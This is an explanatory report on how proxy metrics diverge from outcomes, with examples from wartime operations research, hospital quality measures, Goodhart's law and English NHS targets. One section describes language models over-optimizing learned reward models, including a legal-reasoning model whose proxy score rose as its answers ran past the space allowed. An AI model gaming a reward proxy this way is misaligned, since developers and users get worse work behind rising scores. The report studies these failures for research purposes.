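# Proxy metrics and outcome measures: how evaluators judge progress when the two disagree

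## What proxies and outcomes are, and why evaluators use proxies

A proxy metric is a quantity that people measure because they think it tracks something else that matters more. An outcome measure directly measures the result an activity is meant to produce. Schools use test scores as a proxy for learning, cancer researchers use tumour size as a proxy for survival, and American commanders in Vietnam used counts of enemy dead as a proxy for progress in the war. AI developers use scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, as a proxy for how useful a system will be. Evaluators use proxies because the outcome often arrives late, is expensive to observe, or cannot be observed at all. Proxy and outcome usually move together, but this report covers the cases where they disagree and an evaluator has to decide which to rely on.

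### Guns on merchant ships

Early in the Second World War, aircraft were seriously damaging British merchant ships in the Mediterranean, and the authorities put anti-aircraft guns on some of them. *Methods of operations research* (Morse and Kimball, 1951), a textbook based on wartime analysis for the US Navy, describes the dispute that followed. The guns were expensive and needed elsewhere, and their crews had little training. Analysts found that the gunners brought down the attacking aircraft in only about 4 per cent of attacks, so the guns seemed hardly worth installing, although they made the merchant crews feel safer. The argument went on for nearly a year.

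The analysts then reconsidered the purpose of the guns, which was to protect the ships, and compared ships that fired a gun with ships that had none or did not use it. Naval Gazing's *OR in the Atlantic*, a later popular account of the episode, reports that a level-bombing attack had a 25 per cent chance of sinking a ship that held its fire and a 10 per cent chance of sinking one that fired. The results for dive-bombing were similar. The merchant ships kept their guns, which kept pilots at a distance and spoiled their aim. A count of aircraft shot down does not measure that benefit.

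In this case the number of aircraft shot down was the proxy and the number of ships lost was the outcome. The counting was sound, but the proxy lacked construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. The 4 per cent figure was a good measure of marksmanship and was misleading only when people read it as a measure of protection. Raisbeck (1979), in *How the Choice of Measures of Effectiveness Constrains Operational Analysis*, reviewed mistakes of this kind, most of them his own, and concluded that he and many other analysts had erred more often by spending too little effort on choosing a measure than by spending too much.

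The better measure had weaknesses too. The comparison was not an experiment, and ships taken by surprise would tend to be among those that did not fire, so some of the gap between 25 and 10 per cent may reflect early warning rather than gunfire. In *The Analysts' Bookshelf* (1953), a reviewer at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked how anyone could have decided the matter without knowing how often aircraft attacked a given ship. He also wanted the cost of the guns compared with the losses they prevented, and an estimate of what the same guns would have achieved elsewhere.

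Morse and Kimball's next example is the reverse of the guns, because torpedo nets did well on the proxy but had a poor outcome once their cost was counted. Some merchant ships had booms that held out steel nets to catch torpedoes. The nets stopped about 85 per cent of one type of German torpedo and 20 per cent of another, and they covered three-quarters of the hull. Given the mix of torpedoes that submarines carried, that came to 44 per cent protection, which looked like a strong argument for fitting nets everywhere. About 590 ships received them. Submarines later torpedoed 25 of these ships, ten of which were known to have their nets in use. The analysts calculated that the nets had saved the equivalent of between three and four ships with their cargoes, but fitting the nets had cost about twice what those ships and cargoes were worth.

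### From inputs to outcomes

Evaluators often describe a program as a chain of inputs, activities, outputs and outcomes. Inputs are resources such as money, staff and equipment. Activities are what people do with those resources, outputs are what the activities directly produce, and outcomes are the results the program was meant to achieve. A measurement of any earlier stage can serve as a proxy for the outcome. Earlier stages are usually easier to measure, but more has to go right between them and the outcome.

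Morse and Kimball worked through such a chain for British aircraft hunting German submarines in the Bay of Biscay in the second half of 1942. The inputs were aircraft and crews, and the activity was the sortie, a single flight by one aircraft. A hundred sorties produced about six sightings, half a submarine sunk, and delays that added up to one month of submarine time. The outcome was Allied ships saved, so the analysts estimated in two ways how many ships were saved by sinking a submarine. The first estimate was eight, because a submarine lasted about ten months on patrol and sank about 0.8 ships a month. The second was nearer six, because the Germans needed about six months to train a replacement crew. With the delays added, a hundred sorties saved four or five ships.

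The conversion made it possible to compare tasks that had no output in common. Bombing the submarine bases sank no submarines, but it slowed repairs enough to save about one ship per hundred sorties. Routine convoy escort saved about three. Escorting convoys under threat saved about thirty, but only if the air force knew which convoys were threatened. A commander could not have ranked these uses of his aircraft by counting submarines sunk.

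Nobody observed the ships saved, however, because a ship that would otherwise have been sunk looks like any other ship. Their number was an estimate that relied on several assumptions. Evaluators often use the term "outcome measure" for an estimate built from outputs, which can be wrong for the same reasons a proxy can. Whether a measure is an outcome or a proxy also depends on the question. The number of ships saved is the outcome if the question is how to use aircraft against submarines, but a proxy if the question is whether Britain would have enough food and fuel to go on fighting.

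Medicine has its own version of the chain. In 1966 Avedis Donabedian, a physician who studied health services, divided the evidence on the quality of health care into structure, process and outcome. Structure covers the setting, including buildings, equipment and staff qualifications. Process covers what the staff do for the patient, such as ordering tests and giving drugs. Outcome is what happens to the patient's health afterwards. Structure corresponds roughly to inputs, and process to activities and outputs.

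The scheme implies a test of credibility for both kinds of measure. A process measure is credible only if differences in the process lead to differences in patients' health. An outcome measure is a credible way to judge a hospital only if changing what the hospital does would change the outcome. People tend to remember the first requirement and forget the second, which much of the argument for proxies depends on.

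### The case for proxies

Speed is the most obvious advantage. In the Bay of Biscay the analysts charted, month by month, how much sea an aircraft effectively searched in an hour. They called this the operational sweep rate and calculated it as

Q = (C × A) / (N × T)

where C is the number of submarines sighted, A the area searched, N the estimated number of submarines in it and T the hours flown. In late summer 1942 the rate dropped to about a fifth of its earlier value. German submarines had begun to carry receivers that picked up British radar, and they dived before the aircraft arrived. The British fitted a radar of shorter wavelength, which those receivers could not detect, and by the middle of 1943 the rate had recovered. N was only a rough estimate, which Morse and Kimball thought acceptable if it was right to within a factor of three. A drop to one-fifth was large enough to show through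 an error of that size. The monthly losses of merchant ships across the Atlantic depended on too many other things to give so prompt a warning about one radar set.

Proxies are also easier to attribute to the people being evaluated. *Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care* (2001) lists possible reasons for a difference in death rates between two hospitals: different kinds of patients, different methods of collecting data, chance, or better care at one of them. Health also depends on nutrition and poverty, which a hospital doesn't control, whereas it does control whether a patient with a heart attack gets aspirin.

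The strongest argument for using proxies is statistical. In *Detecting differences in quality of care*, Mant and Hicks (1995) imagined two district hospitals, A and B, each admitting 450 heart attack patients a year. The hospitals had identical populations and the same methods of diagnosis and referral. They differed only in their use of four kinds of drug that trials had shown to save lives: aspirin, clot-dissolving drugs, beta blockers and ACE inhibitors. Hospital A gave none of them, and 30 per cent of its patients died. Full use would have reduced deaths to about 14 per cent, so any death rate at hospital B between those two figures corresponded to some level of drug use. Mant and Hicks then calculated how much data an evaluator would need to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between the hospitals, at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

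| Death rate at hospital B (hospital A: 30%) | Data needed if the evaluator compares deaths | Data needed if the evaluator compares treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | 73 years | 4 months |
| 25% | 3 years (1,350 patients per hospital) | 27 patients per hospital |
| 21% | 1 year (450 patients per hospital) | 12 patients per hospital, under two weeks |

In the middle row, a fall in deaths from 30 to 25 per cent means 22 lives saved a year at a single hospital, but an evaluator who watched only deaths would wait three years to be reasonably sure of seeing it. The number of patients needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the two hospitals. The underlying gap in drug use was 31 percentage points, about six times the 5-point gap in deaths, so detecting it takes about one thirty-sixth as many patients. That accounts for most of the fiftyfold difference between the 1,350 patients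 needed for deaths and the 27 needed for drug use.

Several of the assumptions favoured the death rate. Mant and Hicks assumed that the benefits of the four treatments added up, and they took a high starting mortality. In the trials of aspirin and clot-dissolving drugs, only about 11 per cent of untreated patients died. From that baseline, full treatment would prevent about 5 deaths per hundred patients instead of 16, a difference even harder to detect. Another assumption, which they considered a more serious problem, strongly favoured the process measure. They looked only at care with a proven effect on survival. A skilled cardiac arrest team also saves lives, as do nurses who handle complications well, and an audit of prescriptions would miss both. If such things matter a great deal, the death rate regains some of its value. The process measure also depends on the trials, without which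 data on 27 patients would show only that two hospitals prescribe differently. The calculation therefore shows how well a process measure performs when trials have established that the process works and when the process accounts for the whole difference between the hospitals.

Lilford, Brown and Nicholl (2007) went further in *Use of process measures to monitor the quality of clinical practice*, calling outcomes "a blunt instrument for judging performance" and arguing that outside agencies should stop using them for that purpose. That seems too strong as a general rule. Outcome measures reflect everything that affects the patient, including parts of care that nobody has thought to audit, and those parts can contribute a lot, as the guns on the merchant ships did.

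### Ways of disagreeing, and uses of a metric

A proxy and an outcome diverge when they disagree in level, rate of change or direction. Each type of divergence makes a different kind of decision unreliable.

The proxy, aircraft shot down, put the value of guns on merchant ships near zero when it was in fact considerable. An error of this sort can leave comparisons between guns intact, because a model that shot down more aircraft than another may well have protected ships better too. But the question in the Mediterranean was whether guns were worth their price at all, and answering it required an accurate estimate of their value.

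Forecasts based on a proxy go wrong when the proxy and the outcome change at different rates. In another coastal region that Morse and Kimball studied, aircraft did three-quarters of their flying close to shore, where an hour in the air produced a tenth as many submarine sightings as an hour far out. Moving 2,000 hours a month offshore would have roughly doubled the sightings if the submarines had kept behaving as before. But once planners began to spread the flying more evenly, the submarines in the outer zone grew wary, and the advantage of an offshore hour shrank from tenfold to about threefold. The planners were right to move the hours, because more hours offshore still meant more sightings, but a forecast of sightings based on those hours would have been too high.

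When a proxy improves as the outcome worsens, effort spent on the proxy does harm. Morse and Kimball describe an analyst who noticed soldiers queuing to clean their mess kits at two washing tubs and two rinsing tubs. Washing took three times as long as rinsing, so he had one rinsing tub switched to washing, and the queue almost disappeared. The RAND reviewer invented a reply from a mess sergeant, who said that bacteria multiplied because everyone was rinsing in the same tub, and nearly a third of the unit came down with stomach trouble. In the reviewer's version, the change improved the proxy, queue length, but worsened the outcome, the soldiers' health.

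It also matters how people use a metric. They may only observe it to learn what is happening, as the analysts did with the sweep rate, or they may attach rewards, penalties or resources to it, which makes it a target. Suppose the Admiralty had paid gun crews a bounty for each aircraft they shot down. A crew might then have held its fire until the aircraft was close enough to hit, and given up the early shooting that put pilots off their aim. The count of aircraft shot down was merely uninformative as an observation, but it would have become dangerous as a target. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a statistical link to break once someone uses one side of it for control.

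Mant and Hicks complained that the British health service judged the bodies that bought hospital care by an "efficiency index", which encouraged more activity per pound whether or not it helped patients. Their alternative, an audit of proven treatments, is much closer to what patients need. But it too was a proposal for observing hospitals, and the figure of 27 patients holds only if the staff who fill in the records gain nothing by recording a drug they did not give.

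## How a proxy comes apart from its outcome

Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 paper on British monetary policy by Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England. Economists had estimated a fairly steady relation between the stock of money, national income and interest rates, and from 1971 the Bank relied on it to control the money stock's growth. That year it also freed commercial banks to compete for deposits, and the money stock soon grew much faster than the equations predicted. Goodhart remarked that a pattern found in past statistics is likely to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people now quote a shorter version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) credit to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*.

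Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programs, made a similar point in the same decade. He argued that the more decision-makers rely on a social indicator, the more pressure people feel to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His examples included police crime figures and school achievement tests. Goodhart was describing a statistical relation that stops working as a guide, but Campbell added that the activity itself suffers. When a school drills its pupils for a test, for example, the scores become less informative and the teaching gets worse.

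*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms by which the relation between a proxy and its outcome can fail: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several often operate at once, but they need different remedies.

### Selecting for luck

Suppose an employer ranks applicants by a test score U, which equals their ability V plus independent noise X, such as luck on the day. All three are normally distributed with a mean of zero. An employer who picks the highest scorers is selecting for ability and for luck together, so the people chosen will on average be less able than their scores suggest. The expected ability of someone who scores u is

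E[V | U = u] = u × var(V) / (var(V) + var(X))

If ability and luck have equal variance, each accounts for half of the score on average, so a candidate who scores 4 has an expected ability of 2. If luck has three times the variance of ability, the same candidate has an expected ability of 1.

This is the regressional mechanism. It makes the top scorer's result an overestimate of their ability, but it doesn't change the ranking. With equal variances, a candidate who scores 4 has an expected ability of 2, while one who scores 3 has an expected ability of 1.5. The employer should therefore still hire the top scorer, but expect less ability than the score suggests. If the employer hires on the first test alone, a second test gives an unbiased estimate of the recruit's ability, because the luck in it played no part in the choice. If the employer instead hires on the average of the two tests, the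 variance of the noise halves, and an average of 4 corresponds to an expected ability of about 2.7. Manheim and Garrabrant consider some loss of this kind unavoidable, because selecting on any inexact metric also selects for its error.

The formula assumes a normal distribution, in which very large errors almost never occur. Many real quantities have heavy tails, which means that rare values can be enormous. Suppose that 10,000 people apply for a job, and one record in a thousand contains a typing error that adds 100 points to the score. If the employer shortlists the top 1,000, only about ten will be there because of typing errors, which barely changes the group's average ability. But if the shortlist is only ten people, nearly all of them will be there because of typing errors, and they will be no more able on average than the whole pool.

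Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. In their model, the proxy is the sum of the outcome and independent noise. If the noise is heavy-tailed and the outcome has sufficiently lighter tails, then as an evaluator raises the threshold on the proxy, the expected outcome of whatever passes eventually returns to the average without selection. This happens because a very high proxy score is most likely due to an extreme value of the noise. If the noise is light-tailed and the outcome has no upper limit, stricter selection raises the expected outcome indefinitely.

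El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out a rule of thumb for how selective an evaluator can safely be when the outcome lies between fixed limits and the errors follow a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. As selection tightens, the expected outcome rises at first, then drops sharply. If proxy and outcome have a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than the top 49 per cent can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, the threshold is the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

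Those figures apply to a particular combination of outcome and error. With normal errors, another of their rules of thumb would allow selection down to roughly one in 50 billion at the same correlation of 0.99. When the outcome has a heavy tail, so that a few candidates are exceptional, the problem also appears only under stricter selection. In one such example from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, it appeared at about one in four million. A correlation coefficient does not distinguish these cases. An evaluator who plans to select only the very top scorers needs to know how large the rare errors get, which requires outcome data on those scorers.

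### Leaving the familiar range

The extremal mechanism operates when selection pushes a proxy far outside the range in which anyone checked it. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. An evaluator may have fitted too simple a relation, such as a straight line to a curve, and the error matters only at the extremes. Or the relation may change at some boundary. For example, wind gauges read too low above the speeds engineers designed them for, so measured wind speed predicts damage well in ordinary weather but badly in a hurricane.

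*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a small numerical example, which *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses to show how a proxy that looks informative can end up favouring the worst option. A language model can give three answers to a question. Two are ordinary, each with a probability of 49 per cent, and their true acceptability is 0.9 and 0.6. The remaining answer has a probability of 2 per cent and an acceptability of only 0.4, but it has some superficial feature that the proxy rewards. The proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Anyone who checked the proxy on a handful of typical answers would see it rank the good one above the mediocre one. Now suppose a developer draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The probabilities give these averages:

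| Answers drawn | Average proxy score of the answer kept | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 19 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

With four draws, the developer usually gets the good answer. With 19, the benefit is gone, and with 100, the bad answer has almost certainly been drawn and selected. The proxy score rises throughout. The developer can avoid this by stopping early, or by checking the outcome again at the new extreme before going further. Shrinking the forecast is enough when luck is the only problem, but it does not help here because the ranking itself is wrong.

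### Acting on the metric

An employer who hires high scorers is selecting people whose scores already reflect their ability. A school that coaches pupils to score highly is intervening, and an intervention can raise scores without improving ability. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases of this causal mechanism by where the intervention falls. A teacher who alters the marks changes only the metric. A teacher who trains general exam technique changes a shared cause of the scores on two different tests, after which a pupil's score on one is a weaker guide to the other. An intervention can also change a relation that was correctly understood at the start. In their windmill example, a map of wind speeds may be accurate until the builder puts up so many windmills that they slow the wind.

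El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a case like the windmills. A recommendation algorithm chooses content for a user whose tastes drift towards what they have already seen, and the developer's test underestimates how strongly they drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the test score correlated at 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction. The version with the highest test score, 61,099, scored only 986 on actual satisfaction. The best available version would have scored 56,539 on satisfaction. The simulation is very simple, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer it only as suggestive.

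Evaluators can guard against causal failures by running an experiment that changes the proxy by the intended method and then measures the outcome. More observational data can't replace this experiment, because a drug could improve a clinical sign that is closely correlated with survival and still shorten lives.

### People with aims of their own

The adversarial mechanism needs a second party who knows the metric and wants something other than the outcome. Campbell's law is mainly about this mechanism. The standard example is a possibly untrue story from colonial India, in which the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. People who respond to the reward can also exploit any of the other weaknesses, by looking for extreme cases where the proxy fails or by acting on the metric directly.

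Gaming also undermines the assumption that noise is independent of the outcome. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, dropped that assumption. In the normal case, with c for the covariance between outcome and noise, the expected outcome for a high score u becomes approximately

u × (var(V) + c) / (var(V) + var(X) + 2c)

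They showed that a higher score still means a better expected outcome as long as the outcome varies more than the noise. But suppose the weakest schools inflate their results the most, so c is negative, and inflation varies more than real quality. If quality has a variance of 1, inflation has a variance of 4 and their covariance is −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25. A school that scores 4 then has an expected quality of −1, which is below average, so choosing the top scorer is worse than choosing at random. In a heavy-tailed example where large errors went with poor outcomes, Majka and El-Mhamdi found that the expected outcome fell towards its minimum, and fell faster when the error had the lighter tail. The relationship between error and outcome can therefore matter more than how often large errors occur.

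Evaluators can respond by auditing records, keeping the exact metric secret, choosing a metric that is hard to fake, or making less depend on it. A well-known economic argument supports the last option without assuming that anyone is dishonest.

### Paying for the measured task

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Teaching was one of their examples, since tests measure basic skills better than curiosity or original thinking. The employee has limited effort, and working harder on one task makes work on the others more tiring. A bonus for the measured task therefore increases effort on that task and reduces effort on the rest.

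In a simple example, a teacher is willing to work 40 hours a week for a flat salary and does not mind how the hours are divided between tested skills and everything else. The value of the education is the hours spent on tested skills multiplied by the hours spent on everything else. On a flat salary, the teacher will accept an even split, which is worth 20 × 20 = 400. A bonus for test results gives the teacher a reason to spend all the time on tested skills. The teacher might now work 44 hours, all on tested skills, and the education is worth 44 × 0 = 0. Any bonus, however small, has this effect, so in this example it is best not to pay one.

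That extreme result needs two tasks that are perfectly interchangeable to the person doing them. When the employer can measure task 1 but not task 2, the general formula for the best bonus rate is

b = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r × s² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more tiring as effort on it grows, and C₁₂ describes how much effort on one task makes the other more tiring. The employee's dislike of risk is r, and s² is the variance of the noise in the measurement. The numerator would be B₁ if there were no neglected task. The term after the minus sign is the value of the effort that the bonus draws away from that task. If the tasks are equally valuable and C₁₂ is half of C₂₂, the numerator falls by half. If C₁₂ equals C₂₂, it falls to zero, and it can also become negative.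 A noisier measurement further reduces the size of the best bonus because it exposes the employee to more risk for the same effort.

In this model, weak incentives can be the right response when a metric covers only part of the work, even if it measures that part accurately. An employer who wants strong incentives has to measure the neglected task better or give the two kinds of task to different people. The model leaves out people who care enough about their work to resist the bonus, and the distortion would be smaller for them.

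### Optimising against a reward model

Researchers can measure the process Goodhart described by training a language model. Developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers, fit a reward model that predicts those choices, and adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. People's judgement is the outcome, and the reward model's score is the proxy that training targets.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the classic experiments, using models from the GPT-3 series. Human judgements at every step would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, from which the researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the proxies by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the highest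 scorer, and by reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. For the amount of optimisation they used d, the square root of the KL divergence, which is a measure of how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original. True reward, as the large model scored it, followed these curves:

- best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

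Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. In the best-of-n case, true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, while the proxy score keeps rising. The researchers chose this formula using data on up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training data improved the true reward. A penalty on KL divergence, which developers commonly add to keep the model close to its starting point, worked like stopping early and did not improve true reward at a given distance.

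Gao and colleagues pointed out that simple luck alone can't explain the fall in true reward. With independent normal noise, true reward would have risen more slowly than the proxy but would never have fallen. Heavy-tailed noise could explain the fall, and Kwa and colleagues showed that a KL penalty gives little protection against it, because a tiny share of answers with enormous scores can raise the average reward without limit while barely changing the overall distribution. But when they examined two open reward models, the scores on 16,000 answers from a chat model looked close to normal, though one test on random text was ambiguous. If reward models in general resemble these two, the more likely causes are answers unlike those in the training data and errors that depend on quality.

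Later work has extended and qualified this result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. It found that overoptimization still occurred and that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of true reward.

The original work found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller. They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human judges and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. The law implies that developers should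 let K grow only with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by about 2.3. If every comparison is relevant to the question at hand, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 40 per cent. The judge was still a model, so neither this study nor the 2022 one shows where the peak lies for real human preferences.

Not every imperfect proxy makes true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and others in which true reward could also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. A proxy that adds the same constant to every true score gives every answer the wrong score but still ranks them all correctly, so selecting on it does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the answers that optimisation finds.

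*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal-reasoning model whose proxy score rose during training while its accuracy on 84 test items fell. The share of responses in the required answer format dropped by 79 percentage points because the model kept writing until it ran out of space, and this drop accounts for the entire loss of accuracy. When the model did answer, it was right slightly more often than before, although few answers remained to judge by. Someone who saw only the accuracy figure might have concluded that training had damaged the model's legal reasoning.

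One remedy under study is to train a model against many proxies at once. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses all reward functions that are sufficiently correlated with the true one, so the model gains little by exploiting the quirks of any single proxy. This protects against errors that the proxies do not share, but if all of them reward confident prose, the model can still learn to write confidently.

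### Disputes about the taxonomy and about proxies

The four mechanisms do not form a tidy classification. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online critique, objects that regressional and extremal failures are defined statistically while adversarial ones involve agents with goals, which makes it hard to show that the categories are separate or complete. It also denies that the regressional case is an instance of Goodhart's law, because selecting on a merely noisy proxy does not make it a worse guide. In reply, Manheim accepted that the adversarial category needed more work. He argued that failures involving several agents all reduce to single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

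Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* avoids the mixture by sorting failures according to what the evaluator misunderstood: which things affect which, the shape of the effect, or the distribution of random error. Drug developers who targeted the amyloid plaques of Alzheimer's disease may have made the first kind of mistake, if the plaques are only a symptom. This scheme is more consistent, but it treats cobra breeding as another failure of prediction, even though an evaluator can respond to a cobra breeder in ways that don't work against bad luck. The critique of the regressional case holds for normally distributed noise but not in general, because heavy-tailed noise alone can make a proxy useless among the highest scorers.

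Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with proxies. C. Thi Nguyen describes "value capture", in which a person or institution with rich and subtle values adopts a simple metric and comes to be guided by it instead. He thinks the harm is that the metric distorts their values. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming 2026), Neth agrees that something goes wrong but finds this explanation incomplete. Every proxy leaves out part of what people value, and using one can still be sensible when the full value is too complicated to measure. Neth therefore asks when maximising a proxy leads to bad results.

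His answer uses a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which resources are limited and the proxy covers only some of the features that matter. Maximising the proxy drives every other feature to its lowest possible level, much as the bonus drew the teacher away from everything outside the test. In Neth's example, the goal is to maximise the sum of happiness x and beauty y, and limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ at or below 20. The best total is about 6.6, with x and y equal. Maximising happiness alone gives a total of about 4.25, with no beauty. That is worse than starting with 3 of each, a total of 6, but better than starting with 2 of each, a total of 4. Neth concludes that proxy optimisation does harm in the long run if the world already has so much of some neglected feature that losing all of it would leave things worse than they are now. The model does not predict how soon the decline begins.

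Neth presents the result as support for Nguyen, but the two accounts can disagree about a particular case. A weak university department might start counting publications and do better research as a result. On Neth's account the department has not been harmed so far, but on Nguyen's it may have been, if its members now care about the count for its own sake. This matters in practice because the remedy Neth finds most plausible is to stop optimising when things start to get worse. Somebody in the department would have to notice that the research is declining while the count still rises, and people who have come to judge research by the count are unlikely to notice.

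## What happens when indicators become targets: hospitals and schools

Goodhart's law implies that rewarding a metric makes it less reliable, but leaves open whether the service it measures gets better or worse. England's hospitals offer a good test. In 2001 the Department of Health began publishing an annual rating, from zero to three stars, for organisations in the English National Health Service (NHS). The ratings depended heavily on a few key targets, several of them for waiting and response times. Managers of badly rated hospitals could lose their jobs, while managers of highly rated ones gained more freedom to run their hospitals. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had recently taken control of their own health services, did not reward or penalise performance in this way.

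### Ambulances and emergency departments

Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, called this regime "targets and terror" and collected evidence on how hospitals and ambulance services responded. The reported improvements were large. The target for ambulance services, in place since 1996, was to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but some services managed only 40 per cent in 1999–2000. After the target became a key part of the star ratings in 2002–03, even the worst service reported nearly 70 per cent.

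Health inspectors then found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. In an ordinary record, the number of responses declines unevenly as the times get longer. A corrected record has a spike at eight minutes and very few responses just after it, which strongly suggests that staff had reclassified times between eight and nine minutes. Services also differed in which calls they counted. The share of emergency calls they logged as life-threatening ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent.

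Critics also alleged that some services moved ambulance depots from the countryside into towns. Unlike altering a recorded response time, this helps some patients, because an ambulance based in a town reaches more people within eight minutes. But people in rural areas wait longer.

Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours. The share of patients who stayed longer dropped from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in the spring of 2004. Doctors reported that hospitals had brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring performance. Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Under a separate target, hospitals had 12 hours to find a bed for each emergency patient they admitted, and inspectors found that staff had put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.

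In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96 per cent of patients had spent less than four hours in the emergency department, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed said they had. The official figures overstated how good the service was, but the survey figure had also risen, from 69 per cent two years earlier. Poor memory could explain some of the gap, but it would explain the rise only if patients' memories or the survey methods had changed between the two surveys.

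Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the reported improvement was real, because nobody had systematically audited the data. They recommended auditing the data better and making it somewhat harder to predict how inspectors would measure performance.

### Waiting lists in England and Scotland

Another target limited how long patients could wait to be admitted to hospital for non-emergency treatment. In England, nobody was to be waiting more than 18 months by March 2001, and the limit then fell in steps to six months at the end of 2005. Scotland kept a 12-month guarantee until 2003 but did not publish each hospital's waiting times or threaten hospital managers.

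A hospital could improve its waiting-time figures without treating anyone sooner by suspending patients from the list as temporarily unfit or unavailable, which stopped the count of their waiting time, or by removing them altogether. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, therefore supplemented the official waiting lists with hospital discharge records, which neither government used to judge hospitals against the targets. These records give the dates of the decision to admit and of the admission, so time spent suspended still counts as waiting.

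The researchers subtracted the change in Scotland from the change in England, a method called difference-in-differences. In the discharge records, the share of patients waiting more than six months fell by 6.6 percentage points relative to Scotland, and the share waiting more than a year fell by 3.1 points. These were reductions of about 20 and 60 per cent from the 1997 shares. England also hired more staff over the period, and adjusting for staffing reduced the estimated six-month effect in the official lists from 6.1 points to 3.7.

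The study also found that Scotland's official waiting figures left out patients who had deferred their treatment, patients of low clinical priority and some others. These groups made up 28 per cent of everyone waiting in December 2002. The published figures showed almost nobody in Scotland waiting more than a year, but with the missing patients included, the share was between 9 and 15 per cent. A government can therefore publish misleading figures even when it doesn't penalise hospitals for bad ones.

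A second study, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), examined whether hospitals had shortened waits by neglecting other patients, as the multitask model would predict, by comparing the two countries before and after the policy began.

| Measure | Change in England relative to Scotland |
|---|---|
| Average wait | 13 days shorter |
| Wait that one patient in ten exceeded | 55 days shorter |
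| Non-emergency admissions | 11% more |
| Patients added to waiting lists | 8% more |
| Emergency admissions | no clear change |
| Length of stay, non-emergency patients | no clear change |
| Deaths within 30 days, all admissions | 0.33 points lower (average 1.7%) |
| Deaths within 30 days, heart attacks | 2.1 points lower (average 15.8%) |

Hospitals treated more people and treated them sooner, and the study found no sign that emergency patients fared worse as a result. But much of the 55-day difference comes from longer waits in Scotland. The regression implies that the longest English waits shortened by about 21 days while the longest Scottish waits lengthened by about 34. Whether the targets account for the full difference therefore depends on whether English waits would also have lengthened without them. Wales and Northern Ireland had trends similar to Scotland's, which makes this more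 plausible. Bevan, who had documented the gaming, later co-wrote *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009), a comparison with Wales. According to Propper and colleagues, a 2008 draft by the same three researchers also found that the targets reduced waiting.

A target for non-emergency admissions is unlikely to save people who arrive with heart attacks, so the fall in heart attack deaths suggests that English hospitals may have been improving for other reasons. To address this, Propper and colleagues compared English hospitals with one another. They measured the pressure on each hospital as the share of its waiting patients who would exceed the limit unless treated within the next three months. When that share rose by one percentage point, admissions rose by just under 1 per cent, or about 40 patients at an average hospital. Suspensions rose by about 2 per cent and removals by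 about 2.7 per cent. Death rates showed no relation to the pressure.

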